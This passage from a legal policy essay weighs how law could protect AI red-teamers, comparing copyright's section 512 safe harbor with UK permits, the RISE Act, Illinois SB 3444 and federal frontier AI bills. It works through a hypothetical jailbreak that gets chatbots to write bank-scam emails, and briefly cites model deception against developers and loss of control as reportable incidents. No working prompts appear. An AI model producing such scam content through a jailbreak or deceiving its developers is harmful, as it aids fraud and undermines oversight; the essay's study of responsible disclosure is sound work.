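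An open defense would also be easier to abuse here than in other red-teaming. Longpre and colleagues rely on checks after the research to deter impostors, but an offender who wants the images would already have them by then, and he could file a flaw report as cover. Police would have to disprove his story each time.

Prior permission also benefits testers. A tester who risks a minimum of five years in prison will want to know that she is protected before she starts. If she has to prove a defense at trial, she may be acquitted, but only after an arrest on a charge that could end her career.

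The drawback is that few people will qualify for a permit. A small developer may not be able to afford the fees, and a critic of the government or of a large AI company cannot be sure of fair treatment. Uninvited testers like Southen and Boucher probably would not have had a permit. The companies whose models are being tested are the most likely to get one, and they have an interest in good results. Publishing those results would help, but simple counts could mislead. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* points out that a higher number of harmful outputs may only mean that a company tested more. A regulator that ranked developers by these counts would penalize those that tested most thoroughly.

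A British permit also protects its holder only from criminal liability under British law. Many of the largest developers are American, and a test run from London on servers in Virginia could still raise questions under US federal law.

The case for prior authorization is still the stronger one for CSAM, provided that ministers authorize some testers who are independent of the developers. It is much weaker for other material. For instance, creating a fake intimate image of an adult is an offense only if that adult hasn't consented, so a tester can use a photograph of herself without a permit. Most red-teaming, such as the Korean exercise on university stereotypes, produces nothing illegal to possess. Requiring a government permit for it would exclude most of the people who do it, with little benefit to anyone else.

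## Bills that offer AI developers protection on conditions

Most proposals to protect red-teaming would protect the tester, through a defense in court, a company's promise or a permit. Section 512 protects companies against lawsuits over what their customers do. In AI testing, the developer fits that description much better than the tester does. It serves many users, may be sued over what they make, and receives reports from outsiders about problems that only it can fix. The tester is more like a record label that finds infringing material and sends a notice.

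The main difference is that a host stores material its users have uploaded, whereas a model produces the output itself. *From safe harbours to AI harbours* (Lin and Guan, 2025) gives this as one of three reasons why section 512 fits generative AI badly. The other two are that several firms may share responsibility for one output, and that Congress designed notice and takedown for discrete, stable files. An AI output appears on demand for one user, and the copyright owner may never see it. Flaw reports raise a similar problem. A host can delete a video in a minute, but a developer that learns of a jailbreak may have to retrain its model, and a reworded version of the jailbreak may still work afterwards.

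Lin and Guan propose an "AI harbour", a new section of copyright law that would give each kind of firm immunity if it met duties specific to its role. Data suppliers would disclose where their material came from. Developers would curate their datasets, reduce the model's tendency to memorize works, and watermark its outputs. Deployers, the companies that put a model into a product, would filter outputs, handle complaints and maintain policies on repeat infringers. An "AI Division" of the Copyright Office would certify firms, audit them and endorse technical standards developed with industry.

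The proposal concerns copyright, not testing, but it could unintentionally affect testers. A tester like Reid Southen would look the same to a deployer as the customers its repeat-infringer policy was meant to remove. If the deployer's immunity depended on that policy, it would have little reason to exempt him unless the law required it to.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) calls it the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a transparency mandate. Under the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would be immune from civil suits only over errors its product makes while a "learned professional" is using it to serve a client. The professional must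 have a license or similar authorization, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment. The shield would apply when a doctor asks an AI system about a drug interaction, but not when a patient asks a chatbot the same question at home.

To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and maintain both. The model card describes the sources of the training data, the product's evaluation and performance, its intended uses and its limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including the system prompt, any constitution used in training and the guidance given to human raters. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of known failure modes.

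The specification would help testers directly, because nobody needs a legally risky jailbreak to read a system prompt that the developer has already published.

The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. A developer can also lose it by failing to update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering "a new and material failure mode". A developer that misses the deadline loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused.

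Suppose a tester tells a developer on March 1, 2027, that its medical assistant confuses milligrams with micrograms. If the developer discovers the failure that day, it has until March 31 to update its documents. If it does nothing and a doctor relies on a wrong dose on April 10, the injured patient can sue, but she has to show that an update would have prevented the harm. A patient injured on March 20 could sue only if the developer had acted recklessly or willfully. Section 512 is stricter, since a host that forgets to file its agent's details has no safe harbor.

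The weak point is the word "discovers", because the act does not require developers to accept outside reports, investigate them or leave the sender's account alone. A developer that reads every report will often trigger the 30-day deadline, while one with no reporting address may discover very little. A court could treat a deliberate refusal to read reports as reckless, much as *Viacom* allowed deliberate avoidance to count as knowledge. But a developer that was just disorganized would probably keep its immunity, so the act gives companies a small incentive to be hard to reach.

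According to *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), professionals would keep their duty under the bill to verify a system's outputs and stand behind their advice. Lummis denied that the bill creates "blanket immunity". But if a doctor takes reasonable care and still relies on a wrong answer, and the developer is immune, the patient may recover nothing from either.

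As of April 2026, the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), listed no cosponsors for the bill and no action since the day Lummis introduced it. The bill's proposed effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed.

### Illinois SB 3444

SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in Illinois in February 2026, would protect developers from much larger claims. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. Their developers would not be liable for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that the model helped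 someone create or use, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

A developer would qualify for protection if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and published a report at release summarizing its risk assessments. It could skip both documents for a model it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. It could redact proprietary information, while the RISE Act lets developers redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety.

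OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez as calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and Fortune describes the disagreement as part of a running feud. "All liability" is an exaggeration, because the shield excludes reckless developers and smaller harms. But the conditions are easy to meet. Developers choose their own risk thresholds, and the protocol need only describe "whether and how" they use third parties to assess risk, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so. The size threshold for harms also creates an odd incentive, since a careless developer could owe damages for injuring 99 people but nothing for injuring 100.

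For testers, the timing of the duties matters most. A developer has to follow its protocol only until it releases the model, whereas a host's main duty under section 512 begins when it receives a notice. A developer that ignored a flaw report after release would risk its immunity only if a court found its conduct reckless.

The bill could indirectly protect some testers. A developer with a similar protocol can qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU code, which include the ban on retaliating against selected evaluators. But it can also qualify through an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, and a company that disliked outside critics would presumably choose that option.

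Illinois's SB3444 stalled without a floor vote. The Senate repeatedly extended the bill's committee deadline, then sent it back to the Senate Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to its status page (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). It had moved no further by mid-June.

Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that it requires large developers to undergo annual third-party audits starting in 2028 and gives private parties no right to sue under it. The state thus required audits without offering developers immunity in exchange.

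### Outside testers in the 2026 federal bills

Members of Congress have put forward several bills on frontier AI, all of which rely on somebody outside the developer to check its work.

| Proposal | Stage in early December 2026 | Who would examine developers or their models |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June | Independent verification organizations |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | In committee in the House when last reported in September | Auditors and licensed verification organizations |
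| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Put forward by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organizations |
| MONITOR Act | Announced on December 3 | Independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company |

The July FRONTIER Act would protect testers, but only those with a license. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) reports that these organizations would get broad immunity from suits over the harms they assess, except where their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An independent red-teamer could work for one as a subcontractor. Trahan's summary mentions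 no protection for researchers who test without an invitation. The bill itself may include some, though the summary is detailed enough to mention subcontractors and an annual report on the market for verifiers.

PolicyRisk also describes a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents. The channel would probably be of little use to someone who has found a new jailbreak. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines such incidents as unauthorized access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. A jailbreak that a tester reports before anyone misuses it would usually fall outside this definition.

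*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three newest proposals. MONITOR would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, while the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used, even internally. The paper mentions no protection for uninvited testers in any of the three bills, but its comparison is brief and could easily have omitted one.

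The SAFE text is also unfinished. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes plans for incident reporting, transparency and civil penalties. In it, Representative Don Beyer invites experts to comment, so researchers could still ask for a safe harbor.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page draft on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours. A partial list of the draft's defined terms from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan includes verification organizations but not good-faith research. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the July FRONTIER Act supplied legislative text for one part of the draft.

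Two narrower bills from July 2026 deal more directly with testers' daily work. One (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines an AI security vulnerability as a weakness that a third party could exploit without authorization to undermine a system's "confidentiality, integrity, or availability." A prompt that exposes another customer's data would fit, but a biased answer about universities probably wouldn't. The Justice Department's policy on security research leaves a similar gap. The other bill, from Senator Adam Schiff and three cosponsors (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), would let developers and others share information about security threats. That could help a flaw report reach every affected company, but a tester would still need protection from the company that received the report first.

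States may have more room to act than they did in July. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. That might have blocked a state law requiring developers to accept some flaw reports. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three newest proposals overrides stronger state laws.

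### Limited liability in exchange for accepting testers

A bill could make the way a developer treats testers a condition of its own protection. The developer would get limited liability, such as a cap on damages, for harm caused by a flaw in its model. To keep the cap, it would have to:

- accept flaw reports from anyone, at a published address
- answer each report within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, with a fix, a warning to users or written reasons for doing neither
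- refrain from suing, banning or restricting a tester who acted in good faith

Nobody appears to have proposed this combination. Klyman and colleagues want Congress to protect researchers directly, without offering companies anything. The RISE Act rewards companies without requiring them to accept reports. The EU code is perhaps the closest, but companies that sign it get easier treatment from the regulator and no cap on what injured people can recover.

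The best argument for the design is that a cap on damages would give cautious corporate lawyers a reason to cooperate. It would also discourage account suspensions, which a defense against lawsuits cannot prevent. If the doctoral student who tests medical advice in Yoruba reported that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the company might ban her and do nothing about the dose. If a user took that dose a month later and fell seriously ill, the user's lawyer could cite the ban to have the cap removed. A company that foresaw this would probably leave the student's account open.

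The strongest argument against it is that it protects the student at the injured user's expense. If the company had kept her account open and posted a warning that the user never saw, the user would be just as ill and would recover less money. Under section 512, copyright owners gave up some damages in return for quick removal of infringing copies of their works. A person harmed by a chatbot gets nothing comparable. More testing should make such injuries rarer, but it doesn't compensate someone who has already been injured.

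The student's protection would also depend on someone else suing the company. If the flaw she found never injured anyone, the company could ban her without losing anything, which would be common in research on bias. Congress could remove the cap for every claim after a single act of retaliation, but companies would then hesitate to ban anyone who claimed to be a researcher, including criminals.

Developers would also have to expect substantial damages for a cap to be valuable to them, and *Cox* removed that expectation for internet access providers. The SAFE draft would make a cap more valuable by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, but the draft's sponsors would be unlikely to want to weaken a liability they had just created.

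The objection about injured users rules out a cap on damages, but Congress could offer developers lower government penalties instead. The July FRONTIER Act provides for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A regulator could reduce them for a developer that answered flaw reports on time and took no action against testers, much as the European Commission may reduce fines for companies that sign its code. Injured users could still sue for their full losses. A company facing a penalty would also have a reason not to ban the student, even if the flaw she found had never hurt anyone.

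## The section 512 conditions applied to a red-teamer

A law modeled on section 512 could protect testers directly by barring companies from suing those who met its conditions, whereas lower penalties for developers would protect them only indirectly. A hypothetical case shows which section 512 conditions would suit a tester.

Ines is a freelance translator who tests chatbots in her spare time. She finds a jailbreak that makes them write convincing scam emails made to look like they come from a bank, which they refuse to write when she asks directly. It works on models from three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder and Birch run their models on their own computers, while Cedar offers its model's weights for download. Ines tries the jailbreak 40 times on each model. She uses her own paid accounts at Alder and Birch, makes up a name for the bank, and doesn't send the emails to anyone.

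On Monday, April 12, 2027, Ines reports the jailbreak to Alder and Birch, but she can't find a way to report it to Cedar. Alder starts work on a fix. On Thursday, April 15, Birch suspends her account for attempted fraud. She wants to publish an article about the jailbreak that summer.

A red-teamer combines two roles that section 512 assigns to different parties. She sends a notice, as a record label does, but she also needs legal protection, as a video site does. Some of the conditions would therefore apply to her and others to AI companies.

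### An address and a flaw report

A host that has not registered an agent to receive complaints has no safe harbor. AI developers have no such duty, and their reporting channels can be hard to find. *FLARE-AI* notes that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of reports, and that many researchers did not know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 percent had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Among companies that provide models, the figure was 8 percent, so Cedar would be unusual.

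Some companies already publish a security.txt file, a standard way to tell researchers where to send reports. Anthropic's links to a reporting form and a disclosure policy. A law could require every developer to list an address in a public directory. If a developer didn't, testers could publish without reporting to it first. If Cedar had listed no address, for example, Ines would keep her protection even if she gave it no advance warning. The same rule would have helped Tim Boucher, who published his findings about Midjourney after failing to find a private way to report them.

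The law could also list what a flaw report must contain, as section 512 does for notices. *FLARE-AI* reports that developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the tester reached it and the tester's location. Most forms have a field only for the model's name. Recipients also want to know whether the tester has published the flaw or is about to, because this affects which reports they handle first. Ines would include all of this, along with her contact details and the jailbreak's success rate on Birch's model, 31 out of 40 attempts.

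Ines could not list every wording that gets through. Section 512, as printed in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, accepts a "representative list" when one notice covers many works on the same site. A few sample prompts should likewise be enough for a flaw report. The rule on defective notices would also help, because if Ines forgot the version number, Birch would have to ask her for it before claiming that she had never properly reported the flaw.

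Because the jailbreak affects several companies, she should be able to send them all the same report, as the *FLARE-AI* tool would let her do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes coordination centers that would route reports by subscription, so Meta could sign up for all reports tagged with the name of one of its Llama models. Existing policies are harder to combine. Anthropic says researchers may report similar vulnerabilities to other organizations, but also asks them not to reveal a vulnerability to any third party until Anthropic confirms in writing. If that policy covered jailbreaks, someone who found one on Claude could presumably tell Birch that it worked on Birch's model, but not that it worked on Claude.

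Under section 512(m), hosts don't have to search for infringement. Similarly, Ines should not have to try her jailbreak on every chatbot to find out who else needs a report.

### A fix, or a delay in publishing

A host responds to a valid notice by removing the video. The closest equivalent for a jailbreak is a fix, but only the companies can make one, so Ines's protection can't depend on it. She does control when she publishes and how much detail she gives. The removal condition would therefore have to become a duty on each company to deal with the report and a duty on Ines to wait before publishing.

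Ines should not have to wait to publish until every company has fixed the flaw. Piao and colleagues found that only three of the 11 companies whose policies mention jailbreaks accept reports of them as eligible. Google says it excludes them partly because complete mitigation "may be completely infeasible". If that is right, a tester who had to wait for a complete fix might never publish. A fixed period, such as the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues treat as usual, would let her publish on July 11 whatever Birch did.

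Google also argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a fair reason to ignore someone who gets a chatbot to swear, but not to ignore Ines's jailbreak, because the victim of a scam email may never have used the chatbot that wrote it.

### An appeal against the suspension

An appeal against a suspended account clearly corresponds to the counter-notice. Suppose Ines sends Birch an appeal on Monday, April 19, giving her name and address and stating under penalty of perjury that she was testing in good faith. Under section 512's timetable, Birch would have to reopen the account between May 3 and May 7 unless it sued her first.

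But copying the section 512 procedure would not achieve this. A host that follows it gets immunity from the user's claims, which Birch hardly needs because its terms of service already let it close accounts. Congress would have to make reopening the account a duty.

Two recent suspensions suggest why a deadline would help. On October 23, 2026, OpenAI suspended a security researcher known as log4j for "cyber abuse". According to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), he had used its services to study the software on his own Samsung television, and had about $500 of credit. OpenAI apologized and restored the account 11 days later, after a public row. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* (2026) reports that OpenAI called its blocks on this kind of work accidental.

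A less prominent user describes a worse experience in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The user, a recruiter, says they had pasted in the résumés of candidates for red-team jobs, and that OpenAI rejected an appeal of the deactivation with a form letter and refused to consider another. The post gives only the user's side, and two cases can't show that OpenAI generally treats well-known users better, but a legal deadline would apply to both users equally.

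OpenAI restored log4j's account in seven business days, which is faster than section 512 would have allowed. The statute makes a host wait at least 10 business days so that the copyright owner has time to sue. A company that realizes it has made a mistake doesn't need that time, so the law should set a maximum wait for restoring testers' accounts but no minimum.

### Repeated bad faith and false accusations

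Under a counterpart to the repeat-infringer policy, a tester would lose protection after repeated bad faith. The law should count only findings of bad faith, for example that a tester had threatened to publish a jailbreak unless the company paid her, rather than violations of a company's rules. OpenAI lists repeated violations after warnings among its reasons for deactivating accounts, which is sensible for ordinary users. But Ines had to break Birch's rules dozens of times in a single experiment to measure how often the jailbreak worked.

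A court or an independent reviewer would have to make those findings. The rule for testers would seldom take away anyone's protection, and the court in *BMG v. Cox* rejected a similarly narrow definition of "repeat infringers", but the rule is still better than letting a company disqualify a critic by accusing her several times. A useful precaution in section 512(e) is that notices against a university's researcher don't count if they were false enough to support a claim for misrepresentation.

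In red-teaming too, either side could bring that claim under section 512(f). Ines would have to pay for the losses she caused if she forged transcripts to damage Birch, and Birch would owe her damages and legal fees if it knowingly and falsely accused her of fraud.

Under *Lenz*, an honest mistake is not a knowing misrepresentation, even if it is unreasonable. This is the right standard for flaw reports, because a model's answers vary. Birch's staff might try the jailbreak five times without success and conclude that Ines had invented it. The standard works less well for accusations against testers, because software may suspend an account before any employee has formed a belief about it. To address this, the law could require a person to review each appeal. An employee who still accused Ines of fraud after reading her report and logs would find it harder to claim an honest mistake.

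The remaining condition, a host's lack of knowledge, is the hardest to adapt.

| Section 512 | Counterpart in Ines's case | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agent | An address for flaw reports, listed in a public directory | Yes, if testers need not report to a company that has not listed one |
| Notice | One flaw report to every affected company she can reach | Yes, although the sender is now the person who needs protection |
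| Prompt removal | Action by the companies, and a delay in publishing by Ines | Partly, because some jailbreaks may have no complete fix |
| Counter-notice | An appeal against Birch's suspension of her account | Yes, if the law requires Birch to reopen the account |
| Repeat-infringer policy | Loss of protection after repeated findings of bad faith | Partly, because the company can't be the one to make the findings |
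| Misrepresentation penalty | Damages for forged reports and knowingly false accusations | Yes, but it would not reach most automated suspensions |
| No actual knowledge | None, since Ines meant to produce the scam emails | No |

### Liability for one's own acts

The analogy has a more basic problem than any single condition, which is that Ines typed her own prompts. Section 512 protects a video site from liability for its users' uploads because the site can't check them all. A law that protects Ines has to be justified instead by the public benefit of her work.

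Defenders of the analogy can reply that lawmakers often protect people from liability for their own acts if they meet certain conditions. The security-research exemption from section 1201 does this for someone who breaks the lock on a baby monitor's software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers another model, based on rules that reduce or waive penalties for organizations that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. The protection can exclude serious or bad-faith cases.

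The auditing model fits Ines in one respect, because it protects the party that committed the violation. But she can't correct the flaw, and her violation is the test itself, not something the test uncovered. The reply therefore shows that Congress could protect her, but not that section 512 is the best model. A host's duties mostly begin after someone else has infringed. A law for testers would also need rules about how Ines designs and runs the test, and section 512 provides no model for those rules.

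### Purpose and care instead of lack of knowledge

A host is protected if it doesn't know about an infringing video, or if it removes the video promptly after finding out. Ines knew what she was trying to produce before she typed her first prompt. If she had to stop as soon as she knew she was causing forbidden output, she could never start. This condition would protect someone who got a model to write a scam email by accident and exclude the researcher who set out to measure the problem.

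The best solution is to replace the lack-of-knowledge condition with a test of purpose and care. HackerOne's definition of good-faith AI research is a possible model. Using a made-up bank, leaving the emails unsent and reporting quickly would all count in Ines's favor. Publishing the working prompts on the first day would count against her. Congress would need to extend the definition to cover people who don't use the system, such as the bank customers she wants to protect.

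Birch could argue that Ines mainly wanted readers for her article. The law could reduce disputes over motive by relying mostly on what she did. If she kept a dated plan and a log of her prompts, a judge could use them to see whether she behaved like a researcher.

Care also needs a definition that suits AI. Anthropic's bounty policy tells researchers not to exploit a vulnerability "beyond what is minimally required" to prove it exists. One attempt may prove that a login page is broken, but one scam email proves little about a chatbot. Piao and colleagues report that Meta excludes AI flaws it can't consistently reproduce. Ines's 40 attempts might look excessive to one company and too few to another. The law should allow enough attempts to estimate how often a model fails, as long as nobody outside the test is exposed to the results.

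Ines would still have to act if she learned of harm that she did not intend. If one of the emails contained a real customer's account number, she would have to stop, report it and delete her copy. If she learned that criminals were already using the jailbreak, she would have to tell the companies at once. These duties resemble a host's duty to act on what it knows, and they would not prevent her from starting the research.

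### A published jailbreak cannot be recalled

Mistakes under section 512 are usually reversible, because a site can restore a video. But if Ines publishes her prompts too early, nobody can take them back from the people who have copied them.

A waiting period only partly answers this objection. It works best for Alder and Birch, which can retrain their models or add filters before July 11, so the prompts might no longer work once published. Cedar can release a safer model, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded, which will be as vulnerable in July as they were in April. For a model like Cedar's, keeping the prompts out of the article matters more than delaying it.

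The better reply is that in July, Ines could report which models failed, how often, and how each company responded, without printing the prompts. She could share those privately with researchers who wanted to check her work. This would make the article less useful to scammers, but also harder for other readers to verify. Longpre and colleagues report that AI researchers disagree about whether to release findings, methods or prompts at all, so a default rule in the law would be useful even if imperfect.

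Waiting can also cause permanent harm, because scammers may find the jailbreak on their own and their victims may never recover the money. So the slowest company should not be able to delay publication for everyone. The law could set one date for all the companies, counted from Ines's first report, and let only a coordination center extend it. But that center would hold details of many unfixed jailbreaks. *FLARE-AI* warns that a central collection of flaws could attract attackers, and its own tool does not store reports centrally.

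### Contract claims and lost accounts

Section 512 protects against damages for copyright infringement. A protection that covered only copyright would be nearly useless to Ines, because she has infringed nobody's copyright. Birch's most plausible claim against her is for breach of contract, and Birch has already imposed the penalty she minds most by suspending her account.

Congress could fix the first part of this problem by barring suits for breach of contract, as well as civil claims under the CFAA and section 1201, when they arise from qualifying research. It has overridden standard contract terms before, in the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids clauses in form contracts that forbid customers to post honest reviews. A clause that forbids customers to test a product for flaws is similar, although the company has more reason to worry about how customers test its product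 than about how they review it.

Ines's account is harder to protect, because protection from lawsuits does not oblige anyone to provide a service. A duty to reopen the account would interfere much more with Birch's business, since Birch pays for the computers that answer her prompts and has other users to protect. Birch would still need to be free to enforce ordinary usage limits and to block an account that was sending real scam emails.

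There is a good reason to accept that interference. Ines wants her account back whether or not she fears a lawsuit, so if reporting promptly and delaying publication helped her recover it, she would have a practical reason to do both. Legal protection alone might not seem worth the paperwork to her, because AI companies have rarely sued testers. Internet access providers might reach the same conclusion after *Cox*.

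### The company as complainant and judge

In a dispute over a video, the record label complains and the site applies the procedure. If either side sues, a court decides. The site may remove videos too quickly, but it usually has no complaint of its own about them. Birch would act as both the label and the site. It would accuse Ines of breaking its rules, decide whether she did, and hear her appeal, even though her article could embarrass Birch.

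HackerOne's guidance refers disagreements to best practices and standards. This is fairer than letting Birch decide alone, but the guidance does not name anyone to apply those standards. The 2024 proposal goes further and favors independent review of appeals. Under its draft commitments, a company must not limit research on the grounds that it may be against the company's interests, and must reinstate anyone it has wrongly penalized.

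A simpler answer, based on section 512, is to make the complainant go to court or give up. Birch could keep the account closed after May 7 only by suing Ines, and a judge would then decide whether her research qualified. Since suing a researcher tends to look bad, Birch would probably reopen the account.

The deadline in that rule could also backfire by giving Birch a reason to sue her, which it might never have considered otherwise. Even a weak lawsuit could cost a freelance translator more than the account was worth. It would be safer to let Birch take the dispute to an independent reviewer instead, at its own expense, and to require it to reopen the account if it neither sued nor sought review. The reviewer would need some independence from the whole industry, since companies that all pay the same reviewer share an interest in lenient treatment.

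Criminals would also appeal, and Birch can't know their intentions any more than it can know Ines's. The law could limit appeals to people who reported a flaw before the company suspended them. A scammer could file a report as cover, but he would be telling Birch about the jailbreak he depended on. That safeguard would be too weak for tests involving child sexual abuse material, where prior authorization is still the better approach, but requiring authorization would be excessive for a test that produces scam emails to customers of a fictional bank.

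### How the other rules would treat Ines

The rules and promises that now exist would leave much of her problem unsolved.

| Rule | Protection from a lawsuit by Birch | Help with her account |
|---|---|---|
| Security-research exemption from section 1201 | None against a contract claim | None |
| Justice Department's 2022 policy | None, because it binds only federal prosecutors | None |
| HackerOne's AI statement | Yes, if Birch has adopted it | No promise |
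| EU code, Measure 3.5 | Yes, if Birch has signed and accepted her as an evaluator | Yes, on the same terms |
| British testing defense | None, because it covers only criminal offenses | None |
| Section 512, adapted as above | Yes, if she meets the conditions | Yes, if Birch has a duty to reopen it |

HackerOne's statement would be the most useful to her today if Birch had adopted it, because it already uses a test of purpose and care and covers breaches of the terms of service. But it would not bind Alder or Cedar, and a tester whose jailbreak works on several models needs protection from all their developers. The EU code would give her more protection, but only if Birch accepted a freelance translator as an evaluator and scam emails counted as a systemic risk.

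Congress would do better to start from HackerOne's wording than from section 512 for the basic definition of protected research. A statute could apply that wording to every company and borrow the EU code's more specific rules on conduct, such as the rule against using findings to threaten anyone.

### What only section 512 offers

Section 512 has several procedural features that the other rules in the table lack. The most valuable for Ines is the deadline after which the host should restore the video if the complainant has not sued. The EU code bans retaliation, but its clause on evaluators sets no deadline for a company to undo it.

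The other rules take protection away from a tester who acts in bad faith, but only the penalty for misrepresentation makes a company pay for falsely accusing her. It would probably lead to few successful claims, because it is hard to prove that someone knowingly made a false statement. It might still make Birch more careful about calling Ines a fraudster after reading her report.

The public directory of agents is a smaller advantage, and probably the easiest to copy. The EU code requires developers that sign it to have a public disclosure procedure, but a tester still has to find each one. With a directory, she could look up the affected companies in one place, and a company that wasn't listed could hardly blame her for not contacting it.

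Congress should also copy section 512(l), under which a provider that fails to meet the conditions keeps its other defenses. If Ines published on July 10, a day early, she might lose the safe harbor, but she could still argue that she never entered a closed area of Birch's computers or that her article caused Birch no loss. Without such a provision, a company might argue that Congress meant to make all testing outside the safe harbor unlawful. Sony made much the same argument about section 512 and lost.

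The subpoena procedure in section 512(h), which is found only in section 512, would harm testers if Congress copied it. Birch could unmask an anonymous tester by filing the right forms with a court clerk and serving the subpoena on a coordination center. A tester who wants her account back has to identify herself anyway, but someone who only wants to report a flaw should be able to do so without giving the company her name.
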